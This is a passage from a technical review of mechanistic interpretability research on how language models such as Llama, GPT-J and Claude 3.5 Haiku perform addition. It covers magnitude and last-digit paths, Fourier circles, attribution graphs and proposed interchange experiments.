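A rough magnitude and a last digit are enough to determine a sum because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If a sum ends in 5 and is near 92, it has to be 95, since 85 and 105 are both further away. This suggests a summary of addition in which a magnitude path estimates the sum, a modular path computes its last digit, and the model answers with the number that fits both.

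### The rule and its error rate

Write $m$ for the estimate and $r$ for the last digit. The summary's answer is

$$\text{answer} = r + 10 \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{m - r}{10}\right).$$

The rounding step finds how many tens to add to $r$ to get as close as possible to $m$. For 36 + 59 with an estimate of 92, $(92 - 5)/10 = 8.7$, which rounds to 9, so the answer is 5 + 90 = 95.

The sum is exact whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the true sum is $r + 10k$, where $r$ is its last digit, and the estimate is $m = r + 10k + e$, where $e$ is the error, then $(m - r)/10 = k + e/10$. This rounds to $k$ when $e$ is between −5 and 5. If the estimate is between 5 and 15 too high, the answer is exactly 10 too high.

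The failure rate depends on how widely the estimates scatter. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the last digit is always right, the failure rate is $2\,\Phi(-5/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Wrong answers | Answers wrong by 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | almost none |
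| 3 | 9.6% | fewer than one in a million |
| 5 | 32% | 0.3% |

So nearly all failures are off by exactly 10, and accuracy drops quickly as the estimate gets worse. The same rule works with the remainder on division by another number $n$. The estimate can then be off by up to $n/2$ and still give the exact sum, and the typical failure is off by $n$.

A network doesn't need a separate rounding step to follow this rule, because adding up votes can do the same job. Suppose the magnitude path lowers a candidate's score by $a$ for every unit of distance from $m$, and the modular path gives a bonus $b$ to every candidate with the right last digit. Candidate $x$ then scores

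$$-a\,|x - m| + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \bmod 10 = r].$$

Among the candidates with the right last digit, the one nearest to $m$ scores highest. It is at most 5 away from $m$, so it also beats every candidate with a different last digit if $b > 5a$. Range neurons and modulo neurons together could produce such scores. If the bonus $b$ is too small, a different kind of error occurs, in which the answer is close to $m$ but has the wrong last digit.

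### Where the carry goes

The rule has no carry. When 36 + 59 is added the schoolbook way, the tens digits add up to 8, and the carry from the ones digits raises the result from 85 to 95. Under this rule, the estimate has to select 95 by being closer to 95 than to 85.

The magnitude path must therefore also use the units digits. If it used only the tens digits of the two numbers, and the modular path always supplied the right last digit, two answers would remain, one with a carry and one without. For each last digit $r$, $r + 1$ of the 100 combinations of units digits produce it without a carry and $9 - r$ produce it with one. Always choosing the more likely answer would be right for 75 of the 100 combinations, the most any strategy could achieve. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, so if it uses this rule, its estimate must contain more than the tens digits.

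Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 5 changes it by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4 and the rule never fails. For 36 + 59, the rounded numbers are 35 and 60, and the estimate is 95.

If models do absorb the carry this way, that would help explain why researchers have had trouble finding it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the schoolbook summary of two-digit addition. In a Llama model, DAS seemed to locate the carry at the last token, in the middle layers, but the subspace it found probably held the answer's tens digit, which always changed with the carry in the test pairs. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers could decode the carry from a model's activations. But when they patched in activations from a problem with a different carry, none of the 64 test pairs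 gave the complete answer that the change of carry predicts. They point out that patching in the wrong place could also explain this, so the result is weak evidence that there is no carry to find.

A model could also represent the carry as a continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote out the sum one digit at a time. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the whole part of this amount, 1, is the carry. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this amount with normally distributed noise, and that it gets a digit wrong when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number.

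This is close to the failure derived above, but it predicts a different pattern of errors. Under Wen and colleagues' model, errors should concentrate where the true amount is just above or just below a whole number, and they report that Qwen's errors do. Under the magnitude-and-last-digit rule, the true sum is always 10 away from its nearest rivals, so all sums are equally likely to go wrong if the estimates scatter equally. Wen and colleagues' evidence for their account of Qwen's internal states comes from trained classifiers and two-dimensional maps of the activations, and is only correlational.

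### A swap that separates the rule from schoolbook addition

The magnitude-and-last-digit summary and the schoolbook summary can disagree after an interchange intervention. Take 34 + 45 = 79 as the base and 12 + 19 = 31 as the source:

| What the experimenter copies from the source | Magnitude and last digit | Schoolbook digits |
|---|---|---|
| The magnitude, or the tens digit of the answer | 29 | 39 |
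| The last digit | 81 | 71 |

In this example, the base sum is 79 and the source sum is 31. If only the source's magnitude is copied, the rule gives 29, the number nearest 31 that ends in 9, whereas copying the source's tens digit gives 39. If only the source's last digit is copied, the rule gives 81, the number nearest 79 that ends in 1, whereas replacing the last digit of 79 gives 71. These answers are worked out from the two summaries, not measured on a model.

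An experimenter would have to choose the pairs carefully, because the summaries disagree only when the last digits of the two sums are more than 5 apart. This happens in 20 of the 100 combinations. The summaries agree in 70 others. For example, with 27 + 18 = 45 as the source, both give 49. In the remaining 10, the rule has a tie.

The swap also leaves less room for error in the estimate than an ordinary sum does. If the estimate of 31 is 3 too high, 39 is as close as 29. With a standard deviation of 2, about 7% of such swaps would give 39 even in a network that follows the rule exactly, compared with 1.2% errors on ordinary sums. An IIA somewhat below 100% on these pairs would therefore not be evidence against the summary.

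### Low and high frequencies

Experiments that damage one path at a time give some support to the idea of two paths. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of new problems right. They analysed its activations in terms of Fourier features, which are pairs of directions in activation space that each encode a number as an angle on a circle, repeating after a fixed period. A feature with period 2 distinguishes odd from even, one with period 10 tracks the last digit, and one with a period of several hundred gives the rough size.

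A calculation shows why both long and short periods are useful. Suppose a feature with period $T$ raises the score of candidate $x$ by $\cos(2\pi(x - s)/T)$, where $s$ is the true sum. The correct sum scores 1 at every period. If the sum is 108, the neighbouring candidate 109 scores 0.99993 at period 520, 0.81 at period 10 and −1 at period 2. The long period therefore hardly separates 108 from 109. The short periods separate them clearly, but they give 118 the same score as 108.

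Zhou and colleagues then removed either the low frequencies (periods longer than about 10) or the high frequencies (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the model's blocks. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Blocks filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The kinds of error are more informative than the accuracies. Without low frequencies in the MLP blocks, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right, as expected if only its estimate of the magnitude was damaged. Without high frequencies in the attention blocks, its errors were smaller than 6, as expected if the estimate was still good but the last digit was not. This is causal evidence that the model has separable information about the sum's magnitude and its last digit.

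They conclude that the MLP blocks mainly estimate the magnitude and the attention blocks mainly do the modular part. The claim about attention is less secure. Removing high frequencies from the MLP blocks alone lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but removing them from both the MLP and attention blocks lowered it by 51 points more than removing them from attention alone. The MLP blocks evidently hold much of the same information as a backup. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues traced periods of 2, 5 and 10 to MLP neurons, so the modular role of attention may be particular to GPT-2 XL.

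Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition without first training it on text. It developed no Fourier features and reached only 94.4% accuracy. It was often off by one, as we would expect from a model with a magnitude path but no modular path.

They also found that the errors of ordinary models are mostly multiples of 10: 93% in GPT-J, 73% in Phi-2, and 100% in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This fits the rule but is poor evidence for it, because a model that used schoolbook addition but sometimes dropped the carry would also be off by 10.

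Another error in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain as a forgotten carry. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal sum from questions such as "what month is six months after August?" (where August counts as 8) and copied it into plain addition prompts. The model then tended to answer 14, but the patch also raised the score of 114, sometimes above that of 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place for such questions because the sums are always small. Under the rule, the patch supplies the remainder on division by 100 without a reliable estimate of the size, so the errors are off by 100. When they silenced just two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved to neighbouring answers instead, as expected when a short period is damaged.

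It is unclear how far the frequency account extends to newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace that holds the result of two-digit additions and subtractions. They then swapped only the 11 directions within it that most resemble Fourier features. In Llama3.1-8B this had 84% of the effect of swapping the whole subspace, but in Gemma4-12B-it, a model from 2026, it had only 23%. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, a different task from producing the whole sum in one token. The rule would work with any encoding of a rough size and a last digit, Fourier or not, but the evidence from filtering frequencies may not apply to newer models.

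### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of the two paths comes from a pair of papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method and applied it to addition, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) extended the analysis. The papers cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, and an 18-layer research model.

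A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using artificial units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Haiku, this network had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Replacing the MLP blocks with this network gives a replacement model.

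The replacement model is a rough copy. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original gets right with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local version by fixing the attention patterns at the original's values and adding error terms to make up the remaining differences. The local version gives exactly the original's output because they built it to, so the match is no evidence that it works in the same way.

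An attribution graph is a diagram of this local version. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node directly adds to another. The researchers prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes and group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph contains a last-digit path and a magnitude path. In the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. In the magnitude path, features for the approximate size of each number feed one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "sum near 92". These two paths and a third of intermediate precision meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. The two-variable rule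 therefore already simplifies the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features and explain why they are needed. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If the inputs describe the two numbers separately, the weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. An intermediate layer of features for particular combinations of numbers solves this problem.

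Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, much as Nikankin and colleagues did for neurons. They named the features by reading these plots, so a name like "sum near 92" is a person's interpretation. The arrows come from the replacement model. Neither the names nor the arrows establish what the original model does, so the researchers also intervened on the original model, setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values.

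Intervention experiments support the view that the two paths are separate. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact, while suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes disrupted the magnitude path but not the last-digit path.

The model's answers are harder to interpret. With the ends-in-6 features suppressed, it answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the ends-in-9 features should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers. The 98 doesn't fit an estimate of 92 either, since the number ending in 8 that is nearest to 92 is 88. Either other features put the estimate above 93, or the model chooses the tens digit in some other way.

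The feature for a 6 and a 9 is active in many texts without a plus sign, including astronomical tables and lists of references. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, so the year should be 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit. But if the model's estimate is close to the true sum, no swap of the last digit in 95 or 1995 can distinguish the magnitude-and-last-digit rule from replacing a single digit, because no digit is more than 5 away from 5.

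When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for that prompt contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

The evidence from the graphs is incomplete. An error term could hide a carry, and the researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers.

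Another limit is that the features in Haiku may divide up the work differently from the model's own neurons. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found such a difference when it applied the method to a better-understood task, in which GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The replication found features that promote large numbers, but the most influential one ignored the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

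### Swapping digits in Llama 3

The closest published test of the distinguishing swap used the model's own neurons, and its result counts against the simple rule. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons in Llama3-8B and other models whose activation depends on the units, tens or hundreds digits of the two numbers. They copied the activations of one group at a time from a source problem into a base problem. If the model handles each digit separately, copying the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573.

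In Llama3-8B, the swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Baeumel and colleagues report results at the selection threshold that worked best for each group.

They avoided carries in these problems but tested them separately in Llama3-8B, with 200 pairs of problems such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 347 + 415 = 762. If the digits are independent, copying the last digit of 762 into 578 should give 572. Under the magnitude-and-last-digit rule it should give 582, because 582 is closer to 578 than 572 is. The swap raised the probability of answers like 572 the most, and answers like 582 gained much less.

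But the rule favours the higher answer in only 70 of the 165 combinations of units digits that the design allows. It favours the lower answer in another 70, and the remaining 25 are ties. If the combinations were about equally common, the rule would predict similar gains for both kinds of answer. The lopsided result is therefore evidence against the rule, though weaker than the single example suggests.

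One explanation is that the estimate in Llama3-8B is not a smooth magnitude. Some of the model's heuristic neurons respond to particular tens digits. After a swap of the units neurons, these neurons would still promote answers with a 7 in the tens place, and so favour 572 over 582. A summary of this model would then need a variable for the tens digit. But the intended answer appears in only a third to two thirds of swaps, so a purely digit-by-digit summary isn't faithful to Llama3-8B either.

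## Do many heuristic neurons reduce to a few components?

Heuristic neurons mostly reduce to a few components in one well-studied case. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition, and together they write the sum's position on six circles. It is less certain whether the thousands of heuristic neurons in other layers respond to the same circles, or whether circles describe the model better than decimal digits do.

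### Numbers as angles

A Fourier feature with period $T$ places a number $n$ on a circle at the angle

$$\theta_T(n) = 360^\circ \cdot \frac{n}{T},$$

ignoring whole turns. The table gives the angles for 18 + 4 = 22.

| Period | 18 | 4 | 22 | Angle per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 18° |
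| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 3.6° |

In every row, the angles for 18 and 4 add up to the angle for 22, apart from whole turns. A network could therefore add two numbers by rotating each circle separately, without a carry.

An error of 5 units turns the period-10 angle by 180° but the period-100 angle by only 18°. The rounding rule in the previous section gives the exact sum when the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5. For sums below 100, a period-100 angle that is off by less than 18° is therefore accurate enough. Without the last digit, it would have to be accurate to within 1.8°.

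Periods between 10 and 100 also help. If we add up the cosine scores from the previous section over periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the correct sum scores 4 and a candidate 10 away scores 3.81, so a little noise could produce an answer that is off by 10. If we add periods 20 and 50, the correct sum scores 6 and the candidate 10 away scores only 3.12, about the same as a candidate 1 away (3.06). This calculation gives every circle equal weight, which a real model might not do.

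All six periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 have the same angle on every circle. A network that uses these periods needs another way to distinguish the two numbers.

### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether language models add with such angles. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77%. They proposed that the residual stream at a number's token represents the number $a$ as a line plus four circles:

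$$\mathbf{h}(a) \approx C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \ \text{for}\ T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]^{\top}.$$

They fitted the matrix $C$ by regression, and it turns nine numbers into a full activation vector. They call the whole shape a generalised helix because a line combined with one circle traces a helix, like a coiled spring.

To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers patched it in. For example, they could run a model on 40 + 23, overwrite the state at the first number with the fitted helix for 18, and measure how much the logit of 41 rose. The table shows the average rise in GPT-J at the layer where each replacement worked best.

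| What replaces the state at the first number | Rise in the answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the other number | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. The circles alone had 82%, so the line adds little. Overfitting is unlikely, because a helix fitted on 80% of the numbers still worked on the others, and one fitted after shuffling the numbers had no relevant effect. On three of five tasks other than addition, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix had less effect than the nine directions of greatest variation, so it probably leaves out something those tasks need.

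Kantamneni and Tegmark call the proposed procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained to do modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and MLP blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested this account on single neurons. GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems when they kept only 4,587 of its neurons (about 1%) and set the rest to their average values. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, with the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance. The same form of equation therefore describes thousands of neurons fairly well, but each neuron needs its own 27 fitted parameters,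 so the full description is still long.

The central step is missing from this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLP blocks turn two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which requires multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other, but they could not isolate that computation. Circles alone don't establish the Clock algorithm either, because some small networks use circles in a different procedure, known as the Pizza algorithm. And in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix of the sum had a weaker effect than in the other two. They suggest that its different type of MLP block may be the reason, and think it likely that Llama uses a modified algorithm.

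GPT-J's mistakes fit a code with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, in which the numbers with codes most similar to the correct sum's are 10 away from it. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether such errors were more common when the units digits add up to more than 10, but found no significant difference. They attribute the errors to the last step instead, because GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and are also biased toward smaller numbers.

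A model may use circles because a line is too imprecise for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions on this line gave the right sum less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. This is roughly what we would expect if we treat the misfit as random error in the number. An $R^2$ of 0.997 then leaves a standard deviation of 1.6 units for one number and 2.2 for the sum of two, so the sum rounds to the right whole number about 18% of the time. If the model also had the correct last digit, choosing the nearest number with that digit would fail only about 2.5% of the time. The line could therefore still serve as the magnitude path.

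### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues looked for the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which the Clock evidence was weakest. They tested it on plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?". They then used DAS to search the residual stream at the final position for subspaces that hold each input and the result. The clearest change occurred at the MLP block of layer 18. The table gives the IIA on test pairs.

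| Task | Starting point, before the block | Amount added, before the block | Result, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

On the month questions, the IIA of the starting point falls by about 80 points immediately after this block. So on the calendar and clock questions, the block seems to take in two separate quantities and output their combination. The evidence for such a step is weaker for plain addition. The sum fits in a 16-dimensional subspace after the block, but no subspace of up to 16 dimensions cleanly held either summand before it.

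To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues compared the value vector of every neuron in the block with the subspace that holds the sum. For 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons, the vector's projection onto the subspace was more than 40% as long as the vector itself, a threshold they chose by eye. They then measured how accuracy changed when they removed these neurons and when they kept only these neurons in the block.

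| Task | Full model | The 28 set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 added | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 added | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 added | 93% | 51% | 81% |

These are large effects for 0.2% of a layer's neurons. But in the last column, every attention block and the other 31 MLP blocks still work normally, so the 28 neurons are nearly enough for one step of addition, not all of it. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods, which would make the model's estimates of large sums worse.

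The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's average activation rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and its value vector lies largely in the plane of the circle with that period. The groups write in perpendicular directions, so they hardly interfere with one another. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add together. For "four hours after 18:00", each of the six period-5 neurons adds a vector in its own direction in the plane, scaled by its activation, and the total points to roughly 144°, the angle for 22. These six neurons form a small heuristic ensemble, but they promote an angle rather than particular answers.

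The structure of these neurons may also explain part of what was missing in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama 3 has two key vectors and multiplies the two resulting values. On the hours questions, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours added. In one of them, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Such neurons could supply the products that the trigonometric identity requires. On plain sums, however, all 28 neurons draw both factors from both numbers, so it is still unclear how the model combines the angles there.

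Feucht and colleagues also patched between tasks to test whether the model answers calendar questions by computing ordinary sums. The previous section described one such patch, which changed the answer to "six months after August" to 14 or 114. Across the months questions, the patched model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. On questions that the model normally gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patched model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum (here 30) into a month. Patching also worked in the other direction. The state for 6 + 8 made the model answer "February", and across the months task such patches succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

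The stray answers that are 100 too high occur because numbers such as 14 and 114 have the same angles on all six circles, so a patch that transfers only those circles can't distinguish them. For weekdays, the patches followed a clear pattern only if Monday counted as 5 rather than 1, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

In their last experiment, they trained linear probes on plain sums to find the planes of the circles, then set the angles in calendar questions to those of a chosen sum. The model's answers moved to the chosen month or hour on average, but only when the circles had ten times their normal radius. For some prompts, such as "three months after January", the answers hardly moved. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work for a wider audience, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for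 this reason. No ordinary input produces circles that large, so the experiment shows that these directions can control the answer but doesn't show that they normally do.

The cross-task patches are better evidence because they use natural states. But they move the whole sum at once, so they do not test whether the circles are separate variables. The evidence for separate circles is that the neurons fall into groups and that silencing the two parity neurons blurred the distinction between odd and even answers.

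### Range and modulo neurons as parts of circles

The heuristic types may come from neurons that fire when the sum's angle on one circle is close to a preferred angle. If the circle's period is short, the neuron fires on sums with a particular remainder, like a modulo neuron. If the period is longer than the range of possible sums, it fires in a single interval, like a range neuron. If the period is 100 and sums go up to 600, it fires in the same part of every hundred, like a digit-pattern neuron. The Llama3-8B neuron from the first section that fires on sums with a 6 in the tens place fits this last case well.

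Other neurons in that list fit less well. The one for results from 150 to 180 fires only once between 0 and 300, so its period would have to be about 180 or more, longer than any of the six. The one for results divisible by 8 would need a period of 8. Both are subtraction neurons, and there is less evidence on circles for subtraction.

Baeumel and colleagues directly compared heuristic neurons with digit-position groups, but on a small scale. They inspected the 20 neurons per layer that best distinguished each digit position in Llama3-8B. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons are parts of digit-by-digit processing, but call the finding preliminary. The second example also shows a problem with the labels, because "between 900 and 999" and "hundreds digit 9" describe the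 same three-digit numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, noted that the heuristic neurons reported for Llama3-8B look unlike the ones they found in GPT-J. The match between heuristic types and periods is therefore well supported for the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and fairly well supported for the important neurons in GPT-J, but it is an interpretation for the 3,200 addition neurons in Llama3-8B. One could test this interpretation by fitting a period to each neuron's activations and checking whether a few periods predict the activations better than the hand-made types do.

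### Digits instead of circles

A rival account is that models handle each decimal digit separately. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the model simply added noisy magnitudes, small errors would be the most common.

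They also asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. It was about as accurate on pairs like 121 and 122 as on pairs like 121 and 221, which are a hundred times further apart.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to find a separate circle for each digit. On numbers up to 2,000 that the probes had not seen, they recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Accuracy was far lower in every other base, although base 5 did better than most. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number recovered it less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart, and a magnitude path can be much less precise than that, so this result is not evidence against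 one.

Their causal test gave weaker results. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they rotated one digit's circle by half a turn at layer 3. This should change the digit by 5, so rotating the tens circle should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 15% of the time for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. The rates of exact answers are well above the 0.1% expected by chance, but far too low for a faithful summary.

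The near misses could occur because the model represents each digit on several circles. Suppose it represents a units digit of 3 on circles with periods 10, 5 and 2, and an intervention turns only the period-10 circle, by half a turn, to 8. The period-5 circle already matches 8, because 3 and 8 share a position on it, but the period-2 circle still represents an odd digit. If all three circles count equally, 8 gets a score of 1, while 7 and 9 each get 2.12, so we would expect answers that are off by one. Levy and Geva often found such answers, but they didn't test this explanation.

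Baeumel and colleagues' groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds are more direct evidence that the model computes with digits, since the swaps reported in the previous section changed one digit of the answer in many cases. But the groups are large. In Llama3-8B they include about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer, selected by how well their activations separate problems with different digits in a given position. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by their outputs instead, and found 28. The two counts don't conflict, because a neuron's activation can vary with a digit even if its output hardly affects the answer. Still, a description as short as "three circuits" can refer to a very large part of the network.

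The groups are not fully separate either. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units neurons in Llama3-8B, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points. It rose by 11 points for an answer with both the tens and units digits of the source, and by less than 3 points for one with the hundreds and units digits of the source. Llama3-70B showed the same bias towards neighbouring digits, but OLMo 2 7B showed the opposite bias. Fully independent digits would not produce such a bias. Circles with periods of 20 or 50 could, because their angles depend on both the tens and the units.

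### Are digits and circles the same thing?

To a large extent they are. Write a number below 100 as $10t + u$, with tens digit $t$ and units digit $u$. Its angles, apart from whole turns, are:

| Period | Angle | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $180^\circ u$ | Whether the units digit is odd |
| 5 | $72^\circ u$ | The units digit's remainder on division by 5 |
| 10 | $36^\circ u$ | The units digit |
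| 20 | $180^\circ t + 18^\circ u$ | Whether the tens digit is odd |
| 50 | $72^\circ t + 7.2^\circ u$ | The tens digit's remainder on division by 5 |
| 100 | $36^\circ t + 3.6^\circ u$ | The tens digit |

The three short-period components depend only on the units digit, so the two accounts of the last digit differ only in notation. The three long-period components follow the tens digit, but their angles also shift with the units digit. The maximum shift ranges from 32.4° at period 100 to 162° at period 20.

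As a result, probes can hardly distinguish a true tens-digit circle from a period-100 circle. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the correlation between the two is 0.984 after one is rotated to align with the other. A noiseless period-100 circle would give every tens digit correctly, because after this rotation every number is within 16.2° of its digit's position, and the positions are 36° apart. Levy and Geva's probes would therefore succeed on a model that had only smooth angles. Their half-turn doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since half a turn at period 100 changes the number by 50, the same as changing the tens digit by 5.

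The accounts do differ at the boundaries between tens. From 29 to 30, the period-100 angle moves by 3.6°, as it does between any two consecutive numbers, while the angle on a tens-digit circle jumps by 36°. As a result, only the tens-digit circle needs a carry. In 36 + 59, the tens-digit angles are 108° and 180°, which add up to 288°, the angle for 8, so a carry has to add another 36° to reach 9. The period-100 angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle for 95.

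The most informative experiment would swap the long-period circles between two sums that have the same tens digit. Let the base sum be 20 and the source sum 29:

| What the experimenter copies from the source | Smooth angles predict | Separate digits predict |
|---|---|---|
| The circles with periods 20, 50 and 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | 19 | 29 |

Under the smooth account, copying the long periods moves the estimate to 29, so the answer becomes 30, the nearest number ending in 0. Under the digit account, the answer stays at 20 because both sums have a tens digit of 2. A patch with no effect would also leave the answer at 20 and seem to support separate digits, so the second swap is necessary because both accounts predict a change for it.

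This experiment would naturally be run after the layer-18 MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues found the planes. The experimenter should find the planes with probes and keep them fixed, because DAS trained to produce 30 might do so in any case. Baeumel and colleagues' carry test, in which 572 gained more than 582, is the closest existing experiment and favours digits, at least in Llama3-8B. But their groups contained thousands of neurons chosen for their sensitivity to digits, so the result may not apply to the circles. A mixed result is also possible, since a model could have smooth angles in layer 18 and convert them into digits in later layers.

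### Do different models share the code?

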